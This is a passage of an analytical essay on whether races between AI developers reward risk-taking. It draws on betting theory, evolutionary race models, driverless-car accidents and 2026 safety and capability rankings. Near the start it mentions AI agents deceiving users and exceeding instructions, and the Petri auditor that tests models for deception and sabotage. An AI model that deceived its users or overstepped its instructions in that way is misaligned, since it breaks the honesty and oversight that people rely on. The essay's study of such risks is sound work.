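Deception and a tendency to exceed instructions are also faults that customers would notice. A business that leaves an AI agent to work alone needs to know that it will do the task and report the result honestly. OpenAI may therefore have had good commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back, in which case the delay was not entirely due to caution.

Rinehart (2026) makes a broader version of this objection to the second premise in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. One example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A second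 model then scores the results. Jan Leike, Anthropic's alignment lead, valued Petri for giving researchers a measure they could steadily improve.

Misalignment scores from Petri fell sharply over 2025 even as models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress, which is good evidence that alignment and capability can improve together. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, since researchers at these companies had other reasons to work on alignment. Rinehart describes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as "a different story altogether". If alignment were profitable enough to make every developer careful, xAI should have improved too. Commercial rewards for alignment do little to prevent a shared catastrophe if the least careful developer ignores them.

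The reward is also likely to be weakest for precautions against rare catastrophes. Customers quickly notice a coding agent that lies about its work once a day, but they would not notice a precaution that cut a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, because in most years no catastrophe would happen either way. Most of the benefit would go to people who had never bought the model. A filter against requests for help with biological weapons might make the product slightly worse for biologists, if it sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

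Rinehart's argument draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Stopping because the next step might be dangerous would also give up the knowledge needed to manage the danger. Trial and error works well for faults that are frequent and survivable. But if a model does something disastrous in one of every 10,000 situations, 1,000 independent tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and a company that waits to learn from the first real case may learn too late. Finding such faults requires many more tests, or tests aimed at the situations likely to trigger them, and both can take time that a less cautious rival saves. Rinehart acknowledges that the improvement of 2025 may not continue at much higher levels of capability.

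Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. The essay gives no figures for these losses, and Anthropic has an interest in presenting itself as willing to make sacrifices. But if the account is accurate, it suggests that the benefits Anthropic sees in responsible practices, such as attracting staff and customers, have not always made up for the time or money lost.

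## Whether competition rewards those who take more risk

A developer that skips a precaution saves time but risks a failure that the precaution would have prevented. The third premise, that speed decides who leads, assumes that such gambles tend to succeed. Economists have studied this assumption in general form for decades, and they conclude that whether it holds depends on how long the contest lasts and who bears the loss when a gamble fails.

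### The same bet in a long game and a short one

If each player stakes a fixed share *f* of their wealth in every round on an even-odds bet that wins 60% of the time, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In a long game, about 60% of the rounds are wins, so the logarithm of a player's wealth grows by an average of about 0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*) per round.

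Kelly (1956) showed in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* that growth of this kind is fastest when the stake equals the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 20%. Wealth grows by about 2% a round at that stake but shrinks by about 8% a round at a stake of 60%, even though every bet favours the player. A player who loses 60% needs two wins to recover, and wins are only one and a half times as common as losses. In the long run, wealth shrinks at any stake above about 39%.

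The table gives wealth as a multiple of what a player started with.

| | Stake 20% | Stake 60% | Stake everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all players after 10 bets | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| After 6 wins and 4 losses | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After 10 wins in a row | 6.2 | 110 | 1,024 |
| After 60 wins and 40 losses | 7.5 | 0.0002 | 0 |

Larger stakes produce higher average wealth because a few players become extremely rich. Among 1,000 players who stake 60%, about six win all ten bets and end with 110 times their starting wealth. About 167 win at least eight, which puts them ahead of even a player who stakes 20% and wins all ten. More than 600 end with less than they started with. Anyone who looked only at the richest players after ten rounds would conclude that larger stakes are better. But after 1,000 rounds, there is only about a 4% chance that any of the 1,000 players still has more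 than they started with.

Kelly's rule applies to a game that goes on indefinitely and in which players reinvest what they win. If the game stops after a set number of bets, Kelly noted, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. Someone who is allowed to bet only one dollar a week and cannot reinvest the winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return.

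*Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017) describes an experiment in which 61 finance students and young investment professionals bet on a real coin of this kind. Their average stake was 15%, less than Kelly's rule recommends, but 28% of them went bust. They varied their stakes erratically, and quite a few thought it wise to bet more after a loss. A company that is careful on average could fail in the same way if it takes much larger risks when it is behind.

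### Contests in which only the best result counts

In a patent race, the second-best result may earn nothing, so a competitor loses little by gambling on an exceptional one. Economists had long supposed that only risk-takers would survive such contests. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that the outcome depends on the number of competitors. In their first model, players inherit a preferred gamble and compete in many separate groups, and only the winner of each group has descendants.

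In one of their examples, a safe choice always scores 1, while a gamble scores 2.5 one time in three and 0.25 otherwise, which also averages 1. Against one gambler, a safe player wins two times in three. Against four gamblers, a safe player wins only if all four gambles fail. The chance of that is (2/3)^4, or just under 20%, slightly less than an equal share. Against nine gamblers, it is under 3%. In this example, gamblers win more than their share in any mixed group of five or more.

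The betting game shows a similar effect. After ten rounds, one 60% staker is ahead of one 20% staker about 31% of the time. If five of each play, the richest of the ten is a 60% staker about 63% of the time. The industry has only a handful of frontier developers, and in that range the number of competitors matters a great deal.

Dekel and Scotchmer also consider a single contest among the whole population, which is closer to the race at the AI frontier. Suppose a careful player scores 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a careless one scores 0 or 2. In a large population somebody nearly always scores 2, so the careless players' worse failures have almost no effect on who wins. But carelessness brings no advantage either, and each type dominates about half the time. Risk-takers reliably take over if their best result beats anything careful players can achieve. An AI developer that skips precautions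 may only build what its careful rivals could build later, but in a race for first place, building it sooner may itself be the better result.

Luck makes it harder to learn from the winners. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of the careful. In an example Alchian borrowed from the French mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians play in pairs, tossing a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years a dozen or so. A long run of success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many people started. If ten AI developers each had a 60% chance of success with every new model,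 there would be a 75% chance that at least one of them succeeded with all of its first four.

### What financial markets select for

The coin game has fixed odds, but in a market, prices set the odds, and prices change as wealth shifts between traders. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that a trader whose strategy makes their share of total wealth grow faster than anyone else's eventually owns almost everything. As in the coin game, traders who take extra risk can earn higher average returns and still end up with almost none of the wealth.

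But a taste for risk doesn't always drive traders out of the market. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) prove that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome, survival depends only on how patient traders are and how accurate their beliefs are. An overconfident trader who thinks a crash is impossible will sell protection against it too cheaply and be ruined when it happens. But a trader who likes risk and knows the odds can survive, partly because saving more can make up for a portfolio that grows slowly.

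This result can fail when traders cannot buy or sell claims on some outcomes. Optimists may then bid up the price of an asset so far that better-informed traders spend their money instead of saving it, and gradually lose their share of the wealth. AI development is clearly an incomplete market, since nobody could collect on a claim that paid out after human extinction. Optimistic investors might bid up chip prices and researchers' salaries until people with more accurate beliefs put their money elsewhere, leaving the optimists in charge of the industry.

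### Which kind of contest AI resembles

AI developers reinvest their revenue in chips and staff, as Kelly's rule requires, but competition may not ruin the reckless ones in time. If only six more generations of models remain before AI becomes impossible to stop, as Häggström assumed, that may be too few for reckless developers to lose their early gains. Investors can also rescue a company that has lost its own money.

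Investors may even want a company to take larger gambles than it should if it is to survive. An investor who backed all 1,000 players staking 60% would receive the average result, 3.1 times the money invested after ten rounds, even though most of the players would have lost money. Spreading investments this way works only while companies fail separately, so it offers no protection against a catastrophe that ruins them all at once.

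Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with each generation of models, and a careful one has none. If a disaster closes only the company responsible, the careless developer has a 35% chance of lasting ten generations, and the careful one can take its customers if it fails. If a disaster destroys both companies, there is a 35% chance that both last ten generations and otherwise neither does, so the careful developer never benefits from the careless one's failure. Tan notes that a loss shared equally by all players still cancels out of their comparisons when there are more than two players.

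As long as the competition continues, then, the careless developer has a record as free of catastrophe as its rival's and has saved time on every model. Customers and investors would have good reason to think the precautions were a waste. With five careless developers, the chance of getting through ten generations of models without a catastrophe would be only about 0.5%, but all five would look successful until one happened.

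### Evolutionary models of AI races

Some researchers have modelled AI races specifically, with developers who imitate whoever is doing well. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of up to about 1,000 developers. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and races its neighbours one at a time. Unsafe developers move *s* times as fast and avoid the cost of precautions, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability *p*.

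Suppose the final prize is much larger than any income along the way. Two safe developers each get half the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish *s* times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*, so each gets (1 − *p*)*s* times as much per unit of time. Two developers are therefore better off both being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast.

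But in an evenly mixed population, a safe developer wins half the prize against safe rivals and nothing against unsafe ones, so it averages a quarter of the prize. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against safe rivals and half against unsafe ones, so it averages three quarters of the prize, multiplied by (1 − *p*)*s*. Safety is then more profitable only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. When *p* is between 33% and 78%, imitation spreads unsafe development even though everyone would gain if all developers were safe.

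Those thresholds assume that every developer competes with every other. Placing the developers on a grid, with four neighbours each, made almost no difference. But when a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe development became less common under nearly all conditions. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the best-connected developers permanently safe, and many of the others followed. In long races, making only the best-connected developer safe led the whole population to safety in most runs. When a long race involved little danger, this could be harmful because it discouraged risks worth taking.

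The effect probably arises because others copy a successful hub. An unsafe hub soon has unsafe neighbours, who reduce its winnings, while a safe hub gains from being copied. The benefit mostly disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's winnings by its number of connections, so it seems to depend on the extra income hubs earn by competing in many races at once.

This is limited encouragement for frontier AI. The leading companies nearly all compete directly with one another, so they resemble the fully connected population more than a network with a few hubs. A disaster in the model also harms only the unsafe developer, so safe developers can visibly do better and attract imitators. In a catastrophe that hit everyone, safe developers would not be left better off for others to imitate.

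Fernández Domingos and Han built a smaller evolutionary model to interpret their experiment, and added strategies that respond to the rival's last move. With strong selection, the most successful strategy was to always be unsafe when the maximum private risk was 10%, and to start unsafe and then respond to the rival when it was 60%. Starting safe and then responding was the most successful only at 90%. So even a danger that falls entirely on the person taking it may have to be very large before a cautious strategy does best. But the version of the model that best fitted the participants' behaviour had much weaker selection and more random choice, so these strategies describe people only loosely.

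The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on races with a single winner and neglecting the society around them. Users may reject a product they distrust, and regulators may restrict it. These responses could make caution profitable where the models predict it would lose.

### How driverless cars punished carelessness

In the driverless-car industry, serious accidents hurt the companies involved more than their rivals, and regulators restricted careless companies. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had failed to classify Herzberg correctly, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Uber resumed testing elsewhere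 about nine months later, but in December 2020 it agreed to hand the business to a start-up, Aurora, and to invest $400 million in Aurora.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seemed to be doing well until shortly before it failed. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Within weeks, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

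Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept growing. Its service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo reported 201 collisions there between July and September, counting any contact, however minor. The rate was 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 in the previous quarter.

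Waymo has had safety problems too. In November 2026 the California DMV barred its cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited three cars that had driven into closed construction zones and another that had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Federal regulators are also investigating whether a 2025 recall stopped the cars from passing school buses illegally (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

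Careless companies in this industry suffered for it partly because the harm was visible. A crash happens at a known time and place and usually has a victim, and minor collisions are common enough for regulators to compare companies before anyone dies. Licensing let California stop Cruise while Waymo continued to drive, and later keep Waymo off freeways without ending its city service. Most of the financial loss also fell on the company responsible or its owner. Punishment was still uneven, since Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver in the Uber crash but not the company.

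The case is better evidence that carelessness can be punished than that caution wins. Uber and General Motors also wanted to cut spending on a money-losing business, while Waymo had a head start and a very rich parent company. Alchian's warning about luck also applies, since the case covers only three companies.

American regulators do not license frontier AI models the way California licenses driverless cars, and harm from an AI system can be much harder to trace than harm from a car. A similar system might still work for accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, where a regulator could suspend one company's agents and let its rivals continue. Such a system could remove careless developers before they caused a shared catastrophe, provided that the same habits caused smaller accidents first. If a developer had a 20% chance per generation of an accident that cost it its licence and a 2%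 chance of a shared catastrophe, it would lose its licence first about ten times in eleven. If its only serious failure were the catastrophe, the regulator would have nothing to punish beforehand.

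## What decides who leads in AI: risk-taking, or resources and talent

In November 2026, the companies with the most capable AI models also had the best safety ratings. This seems to conflict with the third premise, that speed decides who leads, because careless companies should be faster. The leaders may have been ahead because they had more computing power, money and talent than their rivals. Or they may have taken large risks that safety ratings don't measure.

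### Three kinds of risk

A company takes a financial risk when it commits to buying computing power that it can afford only if its sales grow. It takes a product risk when it releases a model early, before it knows how well the model works. It takes a catastrophic risk when its safeguards may be too weak to prevent a disaster. Investors and lenders bear most of the financial risk, and the company and its customers bear most of the product risk, but a catastrophe could harm anyone.

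A company can be careful about safety and still take large financial risks. Anthropic had the best safety rating of any developer in 2026, yet it had signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company must pay 70% of that, about $441 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

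SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has one of the worst safety ratings. But its parent, SpaceX, can earn money from AI even if its own models sell badly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. An early release isn't always dangerous. OpenAI took a product risk when it released ChatGPT in 2022, but the model was much too weak to cause a catastrophe.

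The argument that the least cautious competitor sets the pace is mainly about catastrophic risk. A company that wins by borrowing more or releasing earlier supports the argument only if those choices also weaken its safeguards.

### Capability and safety rankings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, such as how they test for dangerous capabilities and how they protect whistleblowers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3, and seven outside experts then assigned the grades. Each company's overall score is the average of its grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

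The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) measures capability with an index that combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. On October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, the best of which scored 58. Google came next with Gemini 4 Argon at 50. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

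The table shows these rankings beside Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power each developer used, in millions of H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The brackets give 90% ranges.

| Company | Safety score, July 2026 | Place in capability, November 2026 | Computing power, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 1st | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) |
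| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2nd | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 3rd | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | Lower | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.65 (F) | Lower | 0.6 (0.6–0.7) |

The table gives no evidence that weak safeguards put a company in the lead. But with only five companies, the three safest would take the top three places one time in ten even if safety had no connection with capability. Those three also probably had the most computing power, so the table cannot separate the effect of safety from that of computing power.

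Other tests put the same companies at the top, but in a different order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

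The apparent link between safety and capability depends more on the date of the comparison than on the choice of test, and a comparison made in August or September would have shown a much weaker link. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers with a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June. In August, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61, about the same as OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's (Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026)). A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given SpaceXAI a failing grade, having found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In a September version of the index, Artificial Analysis placed Meta's best model five points behind the leaders, and Google had no model in the top six.

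Changes within each company don't settle the question either, because xAI and Meta both gained ground while their safety grades moved in opposite directions. xAI's grade fell from a D in the winter index to an F in the summer one, and Grok 4.6 scored 23 points more than Grok 4.3. Meta's grade rose from a D to a D+, and its models also became more competitive.

### Computing power

A developer probably needs a great deal of computing power to get near the front, but having the most does not put it first. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about two-thirds as much as OpenAI. The estimated ranges for Meta's and Anthropic's computing power overlap almost entirely, yet Meta's models ranked lower than Anthropic's in November.

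Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If computing power grew in line with spending, Anthropic's would match OpenAI's in about April 2027. By that estimate, Anthropic took the lead in capability while it still had less computing power, so something else must have helped.

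Chip ownership is an even worse guide to who leads. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but three of them are much better known for renting it out than for their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, while xAI owned most of what it used before SpaceX bought it (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*).

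Google DeepMind's recent gains are better evidence that resources matter. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually strong results to more computing power and more investment in its organisation. Gemini 4 Carbon then scored about ten points higher than Argon. The company's explanation is plausible because Google had as much computing power as anyone and had been behind Meta in September, though a company is unlikely to say that it gained by cutting corners.

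By late November, however, The News International reported that Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu was also calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the recent gains. If that becomes the main source of progress, the effects of computing power and caution will be harder to separate, because a developer that waits before using a new model for research will make less progress with the same chips.

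### Money and staff

Anthropic reached the front without spending most of what investors gave it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash. In the second quarter it earned about $2 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025.

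Much of Anthropic's rise therefore came from selling a product that customers wanted, which let it pay for more computing power. Money alone would not explain the ranking, because every company in the table has either a very rich parent company or access to enormous investment.

The number of employees explains even less about who leads. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff, but still far fewer than Google DeepMind, according to Epoch AI's *AI companies* (2025). Epoch AI warns that the true gap may have been wider, because OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI employees.

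AI companies can buy talent to some extent. A few exceptional researchers may matter more than thousands of others, and companies pay as if they do. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic advertising entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year while its competitors offer top engineers tens or hundreds of millions.

Amodei's account of recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices suggests that caution can attract talent too. But some of that attraction may come from Anthropic's success. Amodei writes that a company influences its rivals more when it is in the lead, and researchers also have ordinary reasons to join a leading company, such as better tools and more valuable shares. The clearest sign that caution attracts talent would be researchers turning down higher pay from a less careful company with equally good models.

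### Leaders that are reckless by an absolute standard

These comparisons mostly measure the companies against one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that anyone who built superintelligence with anything like current methods would cause a catastrophe, so the differences between developers matter little to them. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that Anthropic looks good because observers are "grading on a curve". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10–25%. They write that in a normal industry, a company that chose to endanger billions of people would not win praise for its restraint.

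The safety grades partly support this. For existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. The Future of Life Institute also found that the four companies with the highest overall scores, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. One of the graders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

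If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, comparing only existing developers could miss most of the effect of risk tolerance. Suppose 100 organisations have the money and skill to build frontier AI. Ninety would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, so they never start. The other ten would accept between 10% and 25%, and among them the one with the most computing power wins. An observer who compared only those ten would conclude that computing power alone decided who won, and would miss the ninety that stayed out because of the risk.

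Nobody knows how many organisations considered building frontier AI and decided against it, so the size of this effect is unclear. The effect also supports a weaker claim than the third premise. A company may have to accept a great deal of risk to compete at all, but accepting more may bring no further advantage. In the imaginary example, the developer willing to accept a 25% risk has no better chance of leading than the one that stops at 10%.

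Karpf makes a related criticism without assuming that superintelligence would be fatal. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. By that standard too, the best-rated company is careful only compared with competitors that are also rushing.

### Whether the most reckless companies are also the most incompetent

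Careless companies may fall behind on their own, because bad management could produce both weak safeguards and weak models. The least careful companies would then be the least able to build anything dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that cutting corners is often competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about and played down problems with the 737 MAX's flight control system, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Both firms remain giants in difficult industries. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the misconduct to pressure to bring good products to market sooner and more cheaply. They doubt that a culture of clever corner-cutting has made either company less competitive, even after huge settlements.

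Volkswagen and Boeing remained very capable despite their recklessness, which is all Yudkowsky and Soares need to show to answer the claim about incompetence. The two examples are weaker evidence that recklessness wins. Both companies were very large long before their scandals, and a company of that size can survive a disaster that would destroy a smaller one. Uber's and Cruise's driverless-car businesses did not survive their own disasters. Boeing also delivered fewer airliners than Airbus every year from 2019 to 2025.

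SpaceXAI is a closer example. Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's best model in August, and it completed long office projects in about 53 steps on average, compared with about 103 for Claude Opus 5. It cost 84 cents per task on the capability index. A badly run engineering team would be unlikely to achieve these results. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a headline from July 2025, when xAI won a US Defense Department contract while its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler, so an embarrassing failure evidently did not put off an important customer.

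Some companies with poor safety grades are well behind in capability. DeepSeek, which received an F, had a best score of 36 in September, compared with 53 for the leaders. The gap could be due to incompetence, but it could also be due to a lack of money, which is much scarcer for Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A careless developer held back by a shortage of money and chips could become dangerous as soon as it obtained more.

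### How financial risk could lead to weaker safeguards

In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, although its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By May 2026, that figure was more than $47 billion. Waiting for the sales before ordering chips would have delayed their delivery, so this financial risk probably helped Anthropic to lead.

Other companies agreed to bear part of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders on the remaining $4.5 billion have no such promise and are last in line for repayment. They charge 8.5%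 interest, while most of the protected debt costs 5.75%.

Raising money may therefore be easier for companies that take more risk. A company that orders more chips gives its suppliers a reason to help it borrow, and if the plan fails, others bear most of the loss. Investors don't always reward heavy spending, though. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending, while Anthropic had proved its discipline. By October, Anthropic had also committed to enormous spending.

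Such commitments can make caution more expensive. Suppose a developer earns $17 billion a quarter and spends $10 billion on computing, leaving $7 billion for everything else. If a safety delay cuts its revenue by 20%, to $13.6 billion, and it can cut its computing bill by the same percentage, it has $5.6 billion left, a fifth less than before. If the bill is fixed, it has $3.6 billion left, about half as much as before. A company that cannot cancel its contracts therefore loses much more from the same delay, even if its managers care just as much about safety.

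Anthropic is close to this position. According to Mowshowitz, its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the payments it cannot cancel equal about six and a half years of sales. The contracts run for several years and sales have been growing quickly, so the company may be able to pay easily. But slower growth would put it under severe pressure to release new models on schedule.

Mowshowitz also directly links the business plan to catastrophic risk. On his reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Amodei's proposed law would place speed limits on this kind of research. The developer with the best safety rating is therefore telling investors that it needs to do research its chief executive considers dangerous enough to restrict.

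Competitive pressure has not prevented all restraint. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model and adopted its 14-day waiting period on its own, a month after Mowshowitz concluded that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Those steps were small, but they show that the company could accept some delay.

Anthropic's voting structure may help it resist pressure from investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of its board. Ordinary shareholders would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to drop a precaution. Lenders and suppliers can still put pressure on Anthropic without votes, because it owes them the same payments whatever its board decides.

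### What safety scores leave out

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. For example, it cannot grade how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely publish that. A developer would score badly if it kept excellent precautions secret, and might score well if it published detailed reports and then ignored them.

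Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they have the four lowest scores. The odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 126. Part of the reason is that answering the survey is one of the 37 things the experts consider, so a high score partly reflects openness. Careless companies may also be less willing to answer questions about safety, so the pattern doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

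Success might also produce caution. A company with $131 billion can pay for a large safety team, outside testers and long public reports more easily than one struggling to buy chips. In that case, the leaders' good safety ratings would be a result of their lead rather than its cause. But wealth alone is not enough, since Meta and SpaceX are rich and their AI developers have much lower safety scores than Anthropic.

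### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The order of events would help distinguish these possibilities. If wealth makes companies careful, their spending on safety should rise after funding rounds such as Anthropic's in May 2026, which raised $65 billion. If caution attracts talent, hiring should improve after a company adopts a responsible practice, and some recruits should accept lower pay to work there. If carelessness makes companies faster, a company that drops a precaution should then gain on rivals whose computing power is growing at the same rate.

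A sudden change in a developer's computing power would help test whether resources decide who leads. For instance, SpaceX rented capacity to Anthropic, a rival, for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's safeguards. If Anthropic's models improved faster afterwards while its precautions stayed the same, computing power would be the likely cause. Researchers would need to know how much of the extra capacity went to research, because serving customers also takes a large share. At OpenAI the two uses were roughly equal in 2025.

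A complete record of delayed and cancelled releases would test the effect of caution more directly. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra as a precaution in September and still had the second-ranked model in November. But a single case could easily be luck, or OpenAI might have ranked first without the cancellation. The record would need to include companies that gave up or fell far behind, because a study of today's leaders alone would miss any that caution or recklessness had ruined.

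Most of this information is private. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which could let them compare its actual precautions with its published ones. Until several developers do the same, comparisons of caution with capability will rely mostly on what companies choose to reveal.

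## Why the least cautious player can fix the level of caution for everyone

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives the strongest formal support for the fourth premise, that careful competitors must match careless ones or leave. It describes a contest in which a single keen competitor brings everyone else down to its own level of caution, even if all the others care far more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning.

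### Why everyone ends up equally loose

Each player develops its own version of a technology and chooses how loosely to restrict it. An AI developer might loosen restrictions by letting a model do more without human approval. Looser versions are more powerful and more likely to win the prize. But beyond some level of looseness, the technology causes a catastrophe for every player, and nobody knows that level in advance.

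Polborn's historical example is the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size could do that, it would do so no matter who set it off. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the least cautious choice that anyone makes.

A player that is stricter than the loosest one can then loosen to that level without raising the chance of catastrophe, and doing so raises its own chance of winning. However much it fears a catastrophe, it gains by loosening until it matches the loosest player. An outcome can therefore be stable only if all players are equally loose.

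Up to this point, the catastrophe cancels out of the decision, as in Tan's model. It starts to matter when a player considers going beyond the others, because that would raise the risk for everyone, including itself. Fear of the catastrophe can therefore keep the players at a common level, as long as none of them wants to exceed it.

When all players are equally cautious, the one who values winning most is the most tempted to loosen. The same small loosening would give any player the same extra chance of winning and the same extra risk, so the players differ only in how much they value winning. If loosening isn't worthwhile for the player who values winning most, it isn't worthwhile for anyone. Whether a common level of caution can hold therefore depends only on that player's preferences.

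### A worked example

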